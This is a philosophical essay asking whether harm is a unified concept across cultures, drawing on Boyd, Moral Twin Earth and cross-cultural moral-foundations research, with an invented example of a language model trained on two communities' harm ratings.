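The insult has only the emotional and social part of the cluster. It could still belong with injuries if losing status in a group triggers some of the same defensive responses as an attack on the body. The neighbour's illness clearly belongs to the cluster, but the curse did not cause it. Any harm to the dead relative falls outside the cluster, and so does the undiscovered diary. Feinberg thought that some interests survive their owner's death and that people can suffer setbacks they never learn about, so his account can include both. But his account is less useful for prediction, because we can infer little about what will happen next from the fact that an event sets back someone's interests.

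Harm in the broad sense may be a category like poison. Arsenic, cyanide and carbon monoxide have little in common chemically and damage the body in different ways. They are all poisons because of what they do to an organism. The category is objective, but a doctor who knows only that something is a poison does not know which antidote to use. Similarly, a broken arm and a stolen pension may share only their effect on how a person's life goes. Bodily injury would then be an ordinary natural kind within a much looser category.

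### Thick concepts and shapelessness

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can see even this much unity without sharing the values of the people who use the concept. Their argument concerns thick concepts, such as cruelty and courage, which both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the term to Bernard Williams, who published it in 1985, and contrasts these concepts with thin ones such as "bad". An act can be bad in many ways, but it is selfish only if it involves putting oneself before others.

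Harm is not a standard example of a thick concept. Bradley points out that a falling boulder harms its victim in the same way whether or not a person pushed it, so an event can be harmful without being wrong. A harmful event must still be bad for the victim, and some writers think the concept is more evaluative than that. Jerome Wakefield, who defines mental disorders as harmful dysfunctions, calls "harmful" a value-term based on social norms, a claim that *On Harm* (2021) examines. Joseph Raz held that judgments about harm depend on earlier judgments about rights and duties, as Tahzib explains in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*. Raz's view fits the diary much better than the broken arm, because many people would call posting the diary harmful only if they thought the owner had a right to keep it private.

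In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell doubted that, for every value concept, we can isolate a feature of the world that the concept tracks and that exists regardless of what anyone values. An outsider might try to learn the word "cruel" from a community without understanding why its members object to cruelty. The members apply the word to a man who kicks a dog, to a girl who reads a classmate's love letter aloud, and to parents who ignore a child for a week. These acts seem to have little in common when described neutrally, and McDowell thought the outsider might be unable to predict what else the members would call cruel. Philosophers use the term "shapelessness" for this claim that the things an evaluative concept applies to have no unifying resemblance in non-evaluative terms.

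McDowell argued against non-cognitivists, who think that evaluations chiefly express attitudes such as disapproval. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, replies that McDowell's argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists have to believe. Other philosophers think the description and the evaluation are easier to separate than McDowell's argument implies. Philippa Foot claimed that anything that causes offence by indicating lack of respect is rude. If she is right, at least one thick concept has a neutral condition for its use. Critics replied that the word "lewd" seems to apply to overt sexual displays in the same way, yet people can recognise such a display without condemning it. This reply may show only that a neutral description can settle which acts a word covers without settling whether they are bad.

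Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the best-known argument against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin by observing that moral judgments respond to descriptive information. Someone learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and judges it right. On learning that many more people died as a result, they judge it wrong again. People also learn moral words from a finite number of examples, then apply them to new cases. If the examples had nothing descriptive in common, learning them would be like memorising a random list of numbers, which gives no guidance about the next one. They conclude that there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it, just as speakers can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to write down the grammar.

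In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu defends shapelessness against a related argument by the same three philosophers, which starts from the idea that words apply to things because of how those things are. Tsu finds this idea quite plausible but denies it implies that all acts described by the same moral word have something natural in common.

The learning argument seems to establish some pattern in what people call harm, but a weaker one than a realist about harm would want. Children learn "funny" from finitely many jokes and can apply it to new ones because the new ones amuse them. Funny things therefore share a descriptive feature, that they amuse people, but this feature is response-dependent. The word "harm" could also cover several separate patterns. A child might learn to recognise injuries, thefts and insults separately, from finitely many examples of each, and call them all "harm"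 even if the three groups had nothing in common.

### What a trained classifier adds

If a trained classifier labels new events much as people would, its input must contain a pattern it can use. This appears to support Jackson, Pettit and Smith, especially as the classifier need not care about victims. But the input usually consists of human descriptions, and a word like "brutally" in "the guard brutally beat the prisoner" already expresses a moral judgment. Removing such words would help, but a writer who mentions the prisoner's limp and not the colour of the walls has still chosen the details that matter to people who care about harm.

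McDowell's outsider does not share the community's point of view. A language model is a poor stand-in for that outsider because it was trained on more complaints, apologies and accusations than any member of the community has read. A defender of shapelessness would expect a model trained on so much evaluative language to succeed. Its success shows that people's judgments of harm are regular enough to learn from what they write, but it is weak evidence that harmful events share a feature that someone could identify without those judgments.

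A classifier would provide better evidence if its input were closer to McDowell's neutral description, such as X-rays, blood tests, and records of sleep and earnings before and after an event. Researchers could train it on injuries and thefts, though people would still have to supply the labels, and then test it on humiliations. If it classified humiliations as harms, all three would seem to share some measurable effect. If it identified only the types of harm it was trained on, that would suggest harm is a patchwork, though the records might also have left out the relevant effects.

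### Concept creep

People also change what they count as harmful. Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, argued that psychology's concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had widened in recent decades, horizontally to new kinds of cases and vertically to milder ones. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Later writers extended it to workplaces and the internet, and to behaviour that was less clearly repeated or deliberate. The paper's abstract, which Heterodox Academy reproduces, attributes the trend mainly to growing sensitivity to harm, reflecting a liberal moral agenda. Haslam thought such changes were often well motivated but warned that they could make everyday experience look like illness.

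The 2016 paper relied on case studies, and Haslam (2021) acknowledged that researchers had made few systematic attempts to document the trend. Researchers have since tested it on large collections of text, and Haslam, Dakin and colleagues (2020) review some of this work. To measure horizontal creep, researchers represent each use of a word as a list of numbers based on the words around it, then calculate how much those lists differ. By this measure, "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" have all broadened. For vertical creep, *The Semantic Inflation of "Trauma" in Psychology* examined 825,628 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2017 and found that "trauma" had come to appear in less severe contexts. This change may be linked to the word's growing frequency.

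These measurements fit Haslam's theory but do not establish that the concepts have widened. If sports scientists and historians start writing about trauma, the word will appear in more varied contexts even if everyone still applies it to the same events. "Empathy", which is not a concept of harm, has also broadened by the same measure, so part of the trend may be unrelated to sensitivity to harm. Most of the text is in English, and much of it was written by academic psychologists, who may use these words differently from the public.

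Even genuine widening can have different causes. Doctors once recognised lead poisoning mainly by severe symptoms. Their concern expanded vertically, to much lower exposures, when they found that these also damaged children's brains. The widening of "trauma" might also reflect a discovery that milder events have some of the same lasting effects as severe ones, or it might reflect a decision to treat them alike. Counting words cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers would have to follow people after the milder events and see whether the same symptoms developed.

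## When cultures apply "harm" differently, do they disagree or mean different things?

English speakers may have changed what they count as trauma within a few decades, and societies with separate histories may differ much more over what counts as harm. When two societies differ, one may be wrong, or they may be using the word for different things. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) gives a simple example of the second possibility. Jones says that the national president is a crook, and Smith says that the national president is not. If they mean the presidents of different countries, both can be right. If two populations use "harm" in this way, a model that learns from both has no single feature to track.

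### Mackie's argument from disagreement

In 1977 the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that the variety of moral codes counts against objective values, meaning values that exist whatever anyone thinks of them. His argument has roughly three steps:

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between groups in the same society.
2. People's ways of life explain these differences better than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values, mostly very badly.
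3. The differences therefore give us a reason to doubt that there are objective values.

Mackie gave the example of monogamy, which he thought people approve of because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He knew that scientists disagree too, but he attributed their disagreements to speculation from inadequate evidence.

The last step is weak. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out, people might approve of monogamy because they practise it, whether or not it is good. If Mackie was right about monogamy, realists cannot use people's approval as evidence for objective values, but it does not follow that there are none. *Arguments from Moral Disagreement to Moral Skepticism* considers the more direct argument that if moral realism were true, there would be less disagreement than there is. But realism does not predict how much disagreement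 there should be without an added premise, such as that people in good conditions can find out what is right. Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, reviews several arguments of this kind and concludes that disagreement itself carries almost no weight against realism.

Mackie's conclusion would also leave part of the concept of harm unaffected. If there are no objective values, it might not be an objective fact that a broken arm is bad for the woman, but her arm would still be broken, and a model could still track that.

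### Disagreements about facts

Realists also reply that many moral disagreements come from different beliefs about non-moral facts. People who disagree about the death penalty, for example, often disagree about its effects.

The curse looks like a disagreement of this sort. A believer says the woman harmed her neighbour by cursing her, and a sceptic says she did not. To find out whether they have the same concept of harm, we could ask the believer to suppose that the curse had no effect and the neighbour fell ill by coincidence. If the believer then says the woman did no harm, the two differ only about what causes illness. If the believer says a curse harms its target even when it has no effect, her concept covers something the sceptic's does not. A model trained on stories from the first kind of believer could share the sceptic's concept of harm but have a false belief about curses.

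The burial case is harder because people can object to leaving a man unburied for different reasons. Some may think that the unburied dead suffer. If they gave up that belief, they would presumably stop saying that the dead man was harmed, so they disagree with the sceptic about what happens after death, which is a factual question even if nobody can answer it. Others may think that the dead feel nothing but still have an interest in being properly buried, much as Feinberg thought that some interests survive death. They could agree with the sceptic about everything that happens to the body, the soul and the mourners and still disagree about whether the dead man was worse off, so differing factual beliefs cannot explain their disagreement.

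Populations can also judge an event differently because it affects them differently. The social psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied a "culture of honor" in the American South that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They traced it to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for violent retaliation discouraged others from stealing a man's cattle. A herder who let an insult go unanswered could therefore lose his livelihood, while someone without easily stolen property might lose only some dignity. Two populations could then share one concept of harm, rate the same insult differently, and both be right.

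John Doris and other philosophers draw a conclusion less favorable to realism from the same research. They tentatively argue that Northerners and Southerners would still disagree even if they knew all the facts. But the two groups disagree about when violence is permissible, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on how much harm an insult does.

### Boyd on what moral words refer to

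When people still disagree about harm after agreeing on the facts, we need to know whether they are talking about the same thing. Some philosophers think we should interpret people charitably, so that most of what they say is true. On this approach, two populations that apply "harm" very differently probably refer to different things, and each is mostly right about the thing it refers to. Richard Boyd, who developed the account of kinds as clusters of properties, wanted a theory that allows people to be wrong more often.

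*How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd, 1988) applies to moral words a theory that philosophers developed for words like "water" and "gold". In Boyd's version, a word refers to the property that causally regulates its use, meaning that causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These processes include workable ways of recognising clear cases, passing on roughly true beliefs, and deferring to experts. People could refer to H2O as "water" before they knew any chemistry, because their dealings with H2O shaped how they used the word. Two communities can therefore define a word differently and still refer to the same property.

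On Boyd's theory, a word refers to something only if what people say with the word tends to become more accurate about that thing over time. Suppose lead in the well makes villagers ill, and they say they are cursed. Lead causes them to use the word "cursed", but that is not enough for the word to refer to lead poisoning. The villagers also say that curses come from envious neighbours and that a ritual can lift them, and nothing tends to bring these beliefs closer to the truth about lead. By contrast, they can see who is ill and who recovers, so what they say about illness can become more accurate.

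Boyd proposed that moral goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, together with whatever makes them support one another. He thought mutual respect and political democracy probably help them support one another. On his view, an act is good to the extent that it promotes these things or the conditions that hold them together. He did not give a matching definition of harm, but his account extends naturally to harm as damage to the same goods. If such damage regulates how two populations use "harm", both populations are referring to it, even if their theories of it are very different.

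Boyd also expected some cases to have no answer. One person can be neither clearly healthier nor clearly less healthy than another, even when doctors know everything relevant. The burial might be a borderline case of harm in the same way. Boyd aimed to show that moral realism was defensible, not that it was true, and he admitted that his version rested on optimistic claims about human potential.

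### Moral Twin Earth

The best-known objection to Boyd adapts a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. On Putnam's Twin Earth, the rivers contain a liquid that the inhabitants call "water". It looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and a local replies "Water is not H2O", they do not contradict each other, because they use "water" to refer to different substances.

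In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They deliberate with these words and generally want to do what they call right. But a different property regulates their use of "right". On Earth that property might be producing the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it might be conforming to certain duties. If a lie would make everyone happier but break one of those duties, a visitor from Earth would call it right and a local would call it wrong.

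On Boyd's theory, the two speakers refer to different properties, so both are correct and they don't disagree. Yet they seem to disagree about the lie, unlike the speakers in the water example. If they really do, Boyd's theory is wrong about what "right" refers to.

Horgan and Timmons call such a theory "chauvinistic" because it builds one group's moral standards into the meaning of a word. They argue that it commits its realist defenders to relativism, and that the problem probably arises on Earth too. Putnam described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought it wrong for a government to spend money on welfare or even on public schools. Putnam disagreed. Both were thoughtful, well-informed philosophers, and further reflection seems unlikely to have led them to agree. If different properties regulated their uses of "wrong", then on Boyd's theory they meant different things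 by the word, even though they spoke the same language.

This argument is about "right" and "good", and "harm" may work differently. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord observes that we do not leave it to scientists to discover what "good" refers to. We change our views of what is good as our moral theory changes. With harm, we leave some questions to scientists and answer others with moral theory. Most people would let doctors decide whether a low level of lead harms children, and a population that ignored the evidence would be mistaken. But no doctor can decide whether secretly leaking a diary harms its owner. Boyd's comparison with "water" therefore fits bodily harm much better than it fits the diary or burial cases.

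We can imagine a version of Moral Twin Earth for the burial, in which loss of health and property regulates one community's use of "harm" and loss of standing among kin and ancestors regulates the other's. Members of the two communities argue about whether the missing rites harmed the dead man. To test whether they really disagree, we could ask them to stop using the word. They might then agree that he lost standing but no health or property, and have nothing left to argue about. If they still argue about whether his family had a reason to perform the rites, they do disagree, but about what to do rather than what happened to him.

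### Replies to Moral Twin Earth

Some philosophers distrust the intuition that the two speakers disagree. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended the intuitions against his argument in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Others accept that the speakers refer to different properties but think they are arguing about what the word ought to refer to. Astronomers had a similar debate about whether to keep calling Pluto a planet, and arguments about whether milder events count as trauma may be similar too. But the two planets also share the word "ought", and if it too refers to different properties, the speakers are still talking past each other.

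*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defends Boyd by pointing to his requirement that people be able to learn about a property by using the word for it. A critic who stipulates that one property regulates "right" on Earth and another on Moral Twin Earth must also explain how each community gains knowledge of its own property and not of the other. This makes the thought experiment harder to set up, but I see no obvious reason why two communities could not meet the condition.

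### Can natural properties attract reference?

David Lewis's distinction between natural and unnatural properties suggests another reply. On a view he developed, what a word refers to depends partly on how well a property fits people's use of the word and partly on how natural the property is. People who call iron pyrites "gold" are mistaken, even if they do it regularly, because the element is a much more natural candidate than a mixture of the element and pyrites. Mark van Roojen and others have applied this idea, known as "reference magnetism", to moral words. If one candidate for "right" is far more natural than the rest, speakers on both planets could refer to it, in which case those on at least one planet would be wrong about the lie.

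The reply works only if there is such a property. Producing the most happiness and conforming to duty might be about equally natural, and then naturalness would give no reason to pick one over the other.

Naturalness could favor the wrong meaning of "harm". The causes and effects of bodily injury are much more unified than those of harm in general, so bodily injury may be the more natural candidate. But if "harm" referred only to bodily injury, everyone who says that stealing a pension harms its owner would be mistaken, which is a poor interpretation of populations that all count theft as harm. Lewis can say that fit with usage outweighs naturalness here, but he gave no formula for weighing them. Without one, it is hard to say whether a population that counts improper burial as harm is misusing a shared word or using a word with a different meaning.

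### Fixing reference by what a word is for

People on the two planets seem to disagree because both use "right" to decide what to do. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood holds that this use gives the word its meaning. Roughly, judging that one option is better than another, all things considered, commits a person to preferring it. The word "better" then refers to whatever relation between options makes it correct to reason in this way. On this view, people on both planets refer to the same thing because they reason with their words in the same way, so they can disagree about it.

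Critics ask why moral words should get their reference in a special way. Boyd could apply one theory to "good", "water" and "gold". A theory based on a word's role in decisions doesn't extend to "water", which has no role comparable to that of "good". A theory that covers only moral words may look as if it was designed to produce the desired answer.

Matti Eklund raised a worry about what he calls alternative normative concepts. Suppose that another community has a word with exactly the same role in decisions as our "right", but it refers to a different property. If we ask whether we should do what is right in our sense or in theirs, the answer depends on whose "should" we use, and we have no neutral word for asking which community has the better concept. If such concepts are possible, our word could refer to a real and objective property without that property having any special claim on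 how people live. Wedgwood's approach avoids the worry if a word's role in decisions is enough to fix what it refers to, but that is the point in dispute.

"Harm" has a weaker role than "right" because calling an act harmful only gives a reason against it. Surgeons harm patients when they cut them open, and often they should do it anyway. Calling something "expensive" or "boring" can also give a reason against it, so to distinguish harm from these, we would have to say that it counts against an act because of what the act does to the victim. Both communities in the burial case could accept this and still disagree about whether anything can be bad for a dead man.

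### Response-dependent accounts

Even if colour depends on how people respond to things, a tomato in a closed refrigerator is still red, and someone who sees it under green light can be wrong about its colour. In the 1980s the philosophers John McDowell and David Wiggins used colour to show how values could be real and still depend on people's responses.

McDowell also pointed out that a red thing only has to cause a certain experience, whereas a dangerous thing has to merit fear. Many people fear harmless spiders, but their fear does not make the spiders dangerous. On a similar account, harm would be what merits concern for a victim. A population that felt nothing when foreigners were in pain would then be overlooking harm. But we have to make a value judgment to decide which concern is merited. Wiggins accepted this circularity and thought that people refine their responses and their understanding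 of a value together.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Lewis tried to explain value without the idea of merit. He proposed that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. To value a thing, he thought, is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. We could adapt this to say that an event harms someone if we would value their being spared it after fully imagining what it does to them.

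Lewis listed five questions that his definition raises, including who "we" are. If "we" means everyone, an event is not a harm if people would differ about it even under ideal conditions, and perhaps very few events are harms. If "we" means the speaker's own community, each community has its own property of harm, and the problem of Moral Twin Earth returns. Sean Holland has used Moral Twin Earth against response-dependent accounts. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* replies that his objection depends on his choice of a version that defines value directly by people's responses.

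Whether something is harmful can depend on the victim without depending on who is judging. Chocolate poisons dogs in quantities that people eat safely, but any well-informed judge should agree that it harms the dog. Public insults may be similar. How much an insult harms someone depends partly on how much it humiliates them, and an outsider who would not have minded can still recognise that. A realist about harm can accept that harm varies with the victim. Saying that it varies with the judge concedes more, because two populations could then give opposite verdicts about the same victim without either being wrong.

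### One model trained on two communities

In this invented example, half of a model's text comes from hill villages and half from coastal towns. Each community rates the harm of four events from 0 to 10, and the model learns a single score for each event. If the descriptions do not show which community is judging, the mean of the two ratings gives the smallest average squared error.

| Event | Hill rating | Coastal rating | Model's score |
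|---|---|---|---|
| A man breaks a woman's arm | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A family omits the burial rites | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| A speaker insults a colleague in public | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| A woman pours a friend some tea | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gives the burial and the insult the same harm score, although neither community thinks they are equally harmful. If 60% of the text came from the hills, the burial's score would rise to 5.8 and the insult's would fall to 4.4.

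The model has learned about these events only from text. Its concept may still refer to harm, since a person who has only read about volcanoes can refer to them. Some philosophers deny that language models refer to anything, but we assume here that this model can refer to what the people who wrote its training text were referring to.

On Boyd's theory, what the model's concept of harm refers to depends on how the people it learned from use the word. If damage to the same human goods regulates "harm" in both communities, the concept refers to that damage, and the model's score of 5 for the burial is a compromise between two opinions on a question that may have a right answer. If different properties regulate the word in the two communities, the score depends on both. The concept would have no single referent, because Boyd requires a word to give people knowledge of one property and not of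 others.

"Harm" could still have a single referent under reference magnetism, if one natural property fits the scores well enough. Changing the mix of text would change the scores but, within limits, not the referent. If the burial's score rose from 5 to 5.8, the model would then be either more accurate or less accurate about harm.

Wedgwood's approach is harder to apply to a model that only predicts text, because the model does not use its concept of harm to decide how to treat anyone. The concept would again have to borrow that role from the people who wrote the training text. If people in both communities treat harm to someone as a reason to protect that person, the model's concept might refer to the same thing in both, even though the ratings differ. Developers could give the concept its own role in decisions by training the model to refuse harmful requests. But the model may also refuse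 requests because they are illegal or would embarrass the company, so the concept might then refer to what the company forbids.

If harm depends on the responses of the people judging it, the hill villagers and the townspeople use "harm" to refer to different properties. The model's score describes the average response of a mixed population, which is a real feature of that population but not what either community means by "harm".

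If harm depends on the victim's responses, the model may just be missing information about the victim. Perhaps public insults humiliate townspeople much more than villagers, and each community rated an insult to one of its own members. A model that took account of the victim's community could then use a single concept of harm to score the insult at 8 for a townsperson and 2 for a villager, whoever was telling the story.

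## Do people in different societies share a concept of harm?

In the invented example of the two communities, hill villagers rated a public insult 2 out of 10 for harm and townspeople rated it 8. Insults may humiliate townspeople more, but townspeople may also tend to give higher numbers, or their word for harm may cover more than the villagers' word does. Psychologists who compare real societies have to rule out the same possibilities before treating a difference in ratings as a difference in moral concern.

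### Comparing answers from different groups

Nobody can observe a person's concern about suffering directly, so researchers estimate it from answers to several questions. They usually assume that

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

The trait is the hidden quantity, here concern about suffering. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer we would expect from someone whose trait is zero. The error is anything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word. If we leave out the error, four groups might answer one question as follows.

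| Group | Intercept | Loading | Trait | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

Groups A and B are equally concerned about suffering, but A answers 4 and B answers 5, perhaps because the translated question sounds milder in B's language and is easier to agree with. Group C is less concerned than A but also answers 4. In group D, answers to the question depend less on concern, so the same level of concern produces a lower answer.

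A questionnaire has measurement invariance when it relates to the trait in the same way in every group. Researchers test for three levels, each stricter than the one before:

- Configural invariance: the same questions go together in every group. For example, questions about suffering form one cluster and questions about loyalty form another.
- Metric invariance: each question also has the same loading in every group. Researchers can then compare how the trait relates to other things, such as religious belief.
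- Scalar invariance: each question also has the same intercept in every group. Researchers can then compare the groups' average scores.

Researchers can't observe intercepts directly either, so they infer them from the pattern across questions. If group B is more concerned than group A, its answers should be higher on all the questions, in proportion to each question's loading. If they are higher on only one question out of six, that question probably has a different intercept. This method can miss intercept differences that affect every question. If people in group B agree more readily with everything, all six answers rise together, much as they would if the group were more concerned.

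To choose between the levels, researchers add the restrictions one at a time and see how much worse the model fits. One common measure is the comparative fit index, which equals 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95, and they count a drop of more than 0.01 as evidence against the restriction they just added.

*Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* (Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues, 2020) applied these tests to the belief that good and evil are real forces that influence events, which is relevant to the case of the curse. About 3,200 students took part. The researchers dropped three of the eight questions because the full set did not have the same structure in every group. For the remaining five, the fit index was 0.992 for the same structure, 0.947 for equal loadings and 0.810 for equal intercepts, so the scale failed both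 of the stricter tests. It did better when the researchers allowed small differences between groups and exempted some questions. By the resulting estimates, students in Indonesia believed in such forces most strongly and students in Finland least. The second-highest score came from 100 students in College Station, Texas, who may not be typical of Americans.

Researchers sometimes compare averages even when a questionnaire fails these tests. For *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*, Lee, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) asked 524 health professionals in California, urban France and urban China how far they saw patients' drug misuse as a moral matter. They reported that the Chinese professionals moralised it most, although their questions reached only the configural level. The difference could therefore come from the questions, which they warned the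 groups may understand somewhat differently.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The best-known questionnaire for comparing moral concerns comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. They proposed that moral judgments everywhere build on a few evolved concerns, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The care foundation deals with harm. The 2011 version of the questionnaire has six questions for each foundation. Half ask how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is to a person's moral judgments, and half ask whether the person agrees with a statement.

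One purity statement in the questionnaire reads "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". To answer it as intended, a person must be able to separate disgust from harm. Someone who believes that disgusting acts damage the soul might agree because of harm, but their answer would still count toward their purity score.

If the theory is right, the answers should form five clusters in every society. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier looked for these clusters in 27 countries, using a 20-question version. In each of the first nine countries, the five-cluster model produced a correlation above 1 between two foundations, which is impossible and usually means that a model has too many clusters. They then let some questions belong to different clusters or to more than one. The revised model ran in six of the next nine countries, but its fit index there fell from 0.870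 to 0.819 with equal loadings and to 0.621 with equal intercepts. It ran in only two of the last nine. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, cite this work as a reason for replacing the questionnaire. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' abbreviation for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.)

These failures may come from poor questions rather than differences in moral thinking. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave the short version of the questionnaire to 1,496 students at one Belgian university. The four care questions had a reliability of 0.47, below the usual minimum of 0.70, which means that students' answers were only loosely related. Loadings, which measure how strongly each question is related to the concept it is meant to measure, differed even between men and women at that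 university. If the questionnaire works this poorly within one student body, its failure across 27 countries is weak evidence that those countries have different concepts of harm.

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) obtained better results in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*. They found the five clusters in data from 30 societies, although the loadings differed between WEIRD and other societies. Atari and colleagues object that the study compared two large groups of societies, which can hide differences within each group.

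*Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) presents a more complicated model of the 30-question version. In its British sample, the original five clusters had a fit index of only 0.724. The new model splits loyalty into loyalty to country and loyalty to family and community, and it separates purity from religious sanctity. It also allows for people who rate everything highly. The six care questions still form one cluster, and the six fairness questions form another. The fit index rose to 0.964 in Britain and was similar in three mostly Western samples, but it was 0.932 among 452 students in China, below the usual standard of 0.95. The model estimates 232 quantities, which is a large number for a sample of 452. Zakharin and Bates also fitted each sample separately, so they did not test for equal loadings or intercepts.

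Atari and colleagues wrote new questions and first tested them in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China. They replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. They then gave 50 candidate questions to 3,902 people in 19 other nations, with samples balanced for age and sex, and used the answers to choose the final 36. Their statistical test tolerates some differences between groups, provided no more than about 25% of the loadings or intercepts deviate. Care had the best results of the six foundations, with no deviating loadings and only 5.3% of its intercepts deviating (6 of 114). Purity had the worst, with 39.5% of its intercepts deviating.

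This is the best questionnaire evidence that people in different societies share a concern about suffering, but it is not clear that they share a category of harm. The six care questions ask whether people feel for those who suffer and whether they consider compassion a virtue, but not which events are harmful. Two people could answer all six identically and still disagree about whether leaving a man unburied harms him.

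Average care scores ranged from 3.03 out of 5 in Japan to 4.38 in Egypt. Japan also had the lowest average for equality, proportionality, loyalty and authority. The Japanese participants may care less about nearly everything the questionnaire covers, or they may avoid the top of the scale. If they avoid it on every question, the invariance test could fail to detect this habit.

Participants in the 19 nations also answered in only six languages. In 14 of the nations, they used English, Spanish or French. Participants in Kenya and Nigeria, for example, answered in English. The results therefore provide less evidence about translation than the number of nations suggests.

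Care can also relate differently to other moral concerns across societies. In American data, care clusters with fairness or equality, separately from loyalty, authority and purity. Atari and colleagues found two clusters in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru, but only one in the other 16 nations. In those 16, compassion is not a separate part of morality in the way it appears to be in the United States. A researcher who looked there for a concern about suffering independent of respect for authority might not find one, even though people cared about suffering just as much.

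### How people judge particular acts

Questions about compassion are abstract, so some researchers ask people to judge specific acts. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias described acts that offend people but seem to hurt nobody. In one story, a woman cuts up an old flag and uses the pieces to clean her bathroom. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. They interviewed 360 adults and children of high and low social class in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Recife and Porto Alegre.

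Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as breaches of convention or matters of personal choice. Most of the other participants, especially in Brazil, judged them morally wrong. Among the people who moralised, emotional reactions to an act predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about its harmfulness did. Comparing countries alone would have hidden the effect of social class. Haidt later wrote that class made a much larger difference than city, so well-educated people in the three cities resembled each other more than they resembled their poorer neighbours.

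H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*, studied whether 322 people in ten societies excuse accidents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and a rural community in Ukraine. Participants judged stories in which someone took another person's property, struck someone, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, either deliberately or by accident. People in every society gave some weight to the reasons behind an act, but the amount varied greatly. Intention mattered much less to people on Yasawa Island in Fiji and to Himba herders in Namibia than to people in Los Angeles.

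These results concern blame more than harm. Poisoned water makes people just as ill whether someone poisoned it deliberately or by accident. A Himba herder and an office worker in Los Angeles could agree completely about what happened to the victims but disagree about how badly the poisoner behaved. The study would be evidence of different concepts of harm only if people in Los Angeles thought a deliberate act left the victims worse off than an accident with the same effects.

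In *Immorality East and West*, Emma Buchtel and colleagues (2015) compared how Chinese and Western people use the word "immoral". The first two studies, with 609 and 480 people, collected examples of immoral behaviour from ordinary people and compared which acts each group called immoral. A third, with 443 people, tested whether these acts stood out as harmful or as uncivilised. Westerners linked immorality closely to harm, while Chinese participants were more likely to use the word for uncivilised behaviour, such as spitting in the street, than for exceptionally harmful acts.

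The Chinese participants may still have thought killing was harmful and unacceptable. They may think of it as a crime, and the Chinese word that translators use for "immoral" may apply more naturally to bad manners. A researcher who trained a probe on acts that Chinese writers call immoral might therefore find a direction for incivility and mistake it for a Chinese concept of harm.

### Who can be harmed?

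People who agree about what harm is may still disagree about who or what can suffer it. *Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern* examined how much moral concern 6,665 people in 41 cultural groups had for different people and things. Earlier studies in English-speaking countries had found a regular order: family and friends, members of one's own group, outsiders, the environment and, last, criminals. On average across the 41 groups, 11 of the 13 rankings in this order held. Countries culturally closer to the original American sample had an order more similar to the original one.

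The groups disagreed most about outsiders and nature. In *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?*, Dolan (2026) reports that 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. The participants were students, who may differ less between countries than older or less educated people do.

A ranking of concern is only indirect evidence of what people count as harm. People who rank a murderer last presumably still think that a broken arm harms him, but they mind less. Similarly, someone could rank a foreigner above a forest either because they think that felling the forest harms it but matters less, or because they think a forest can't be harmed.

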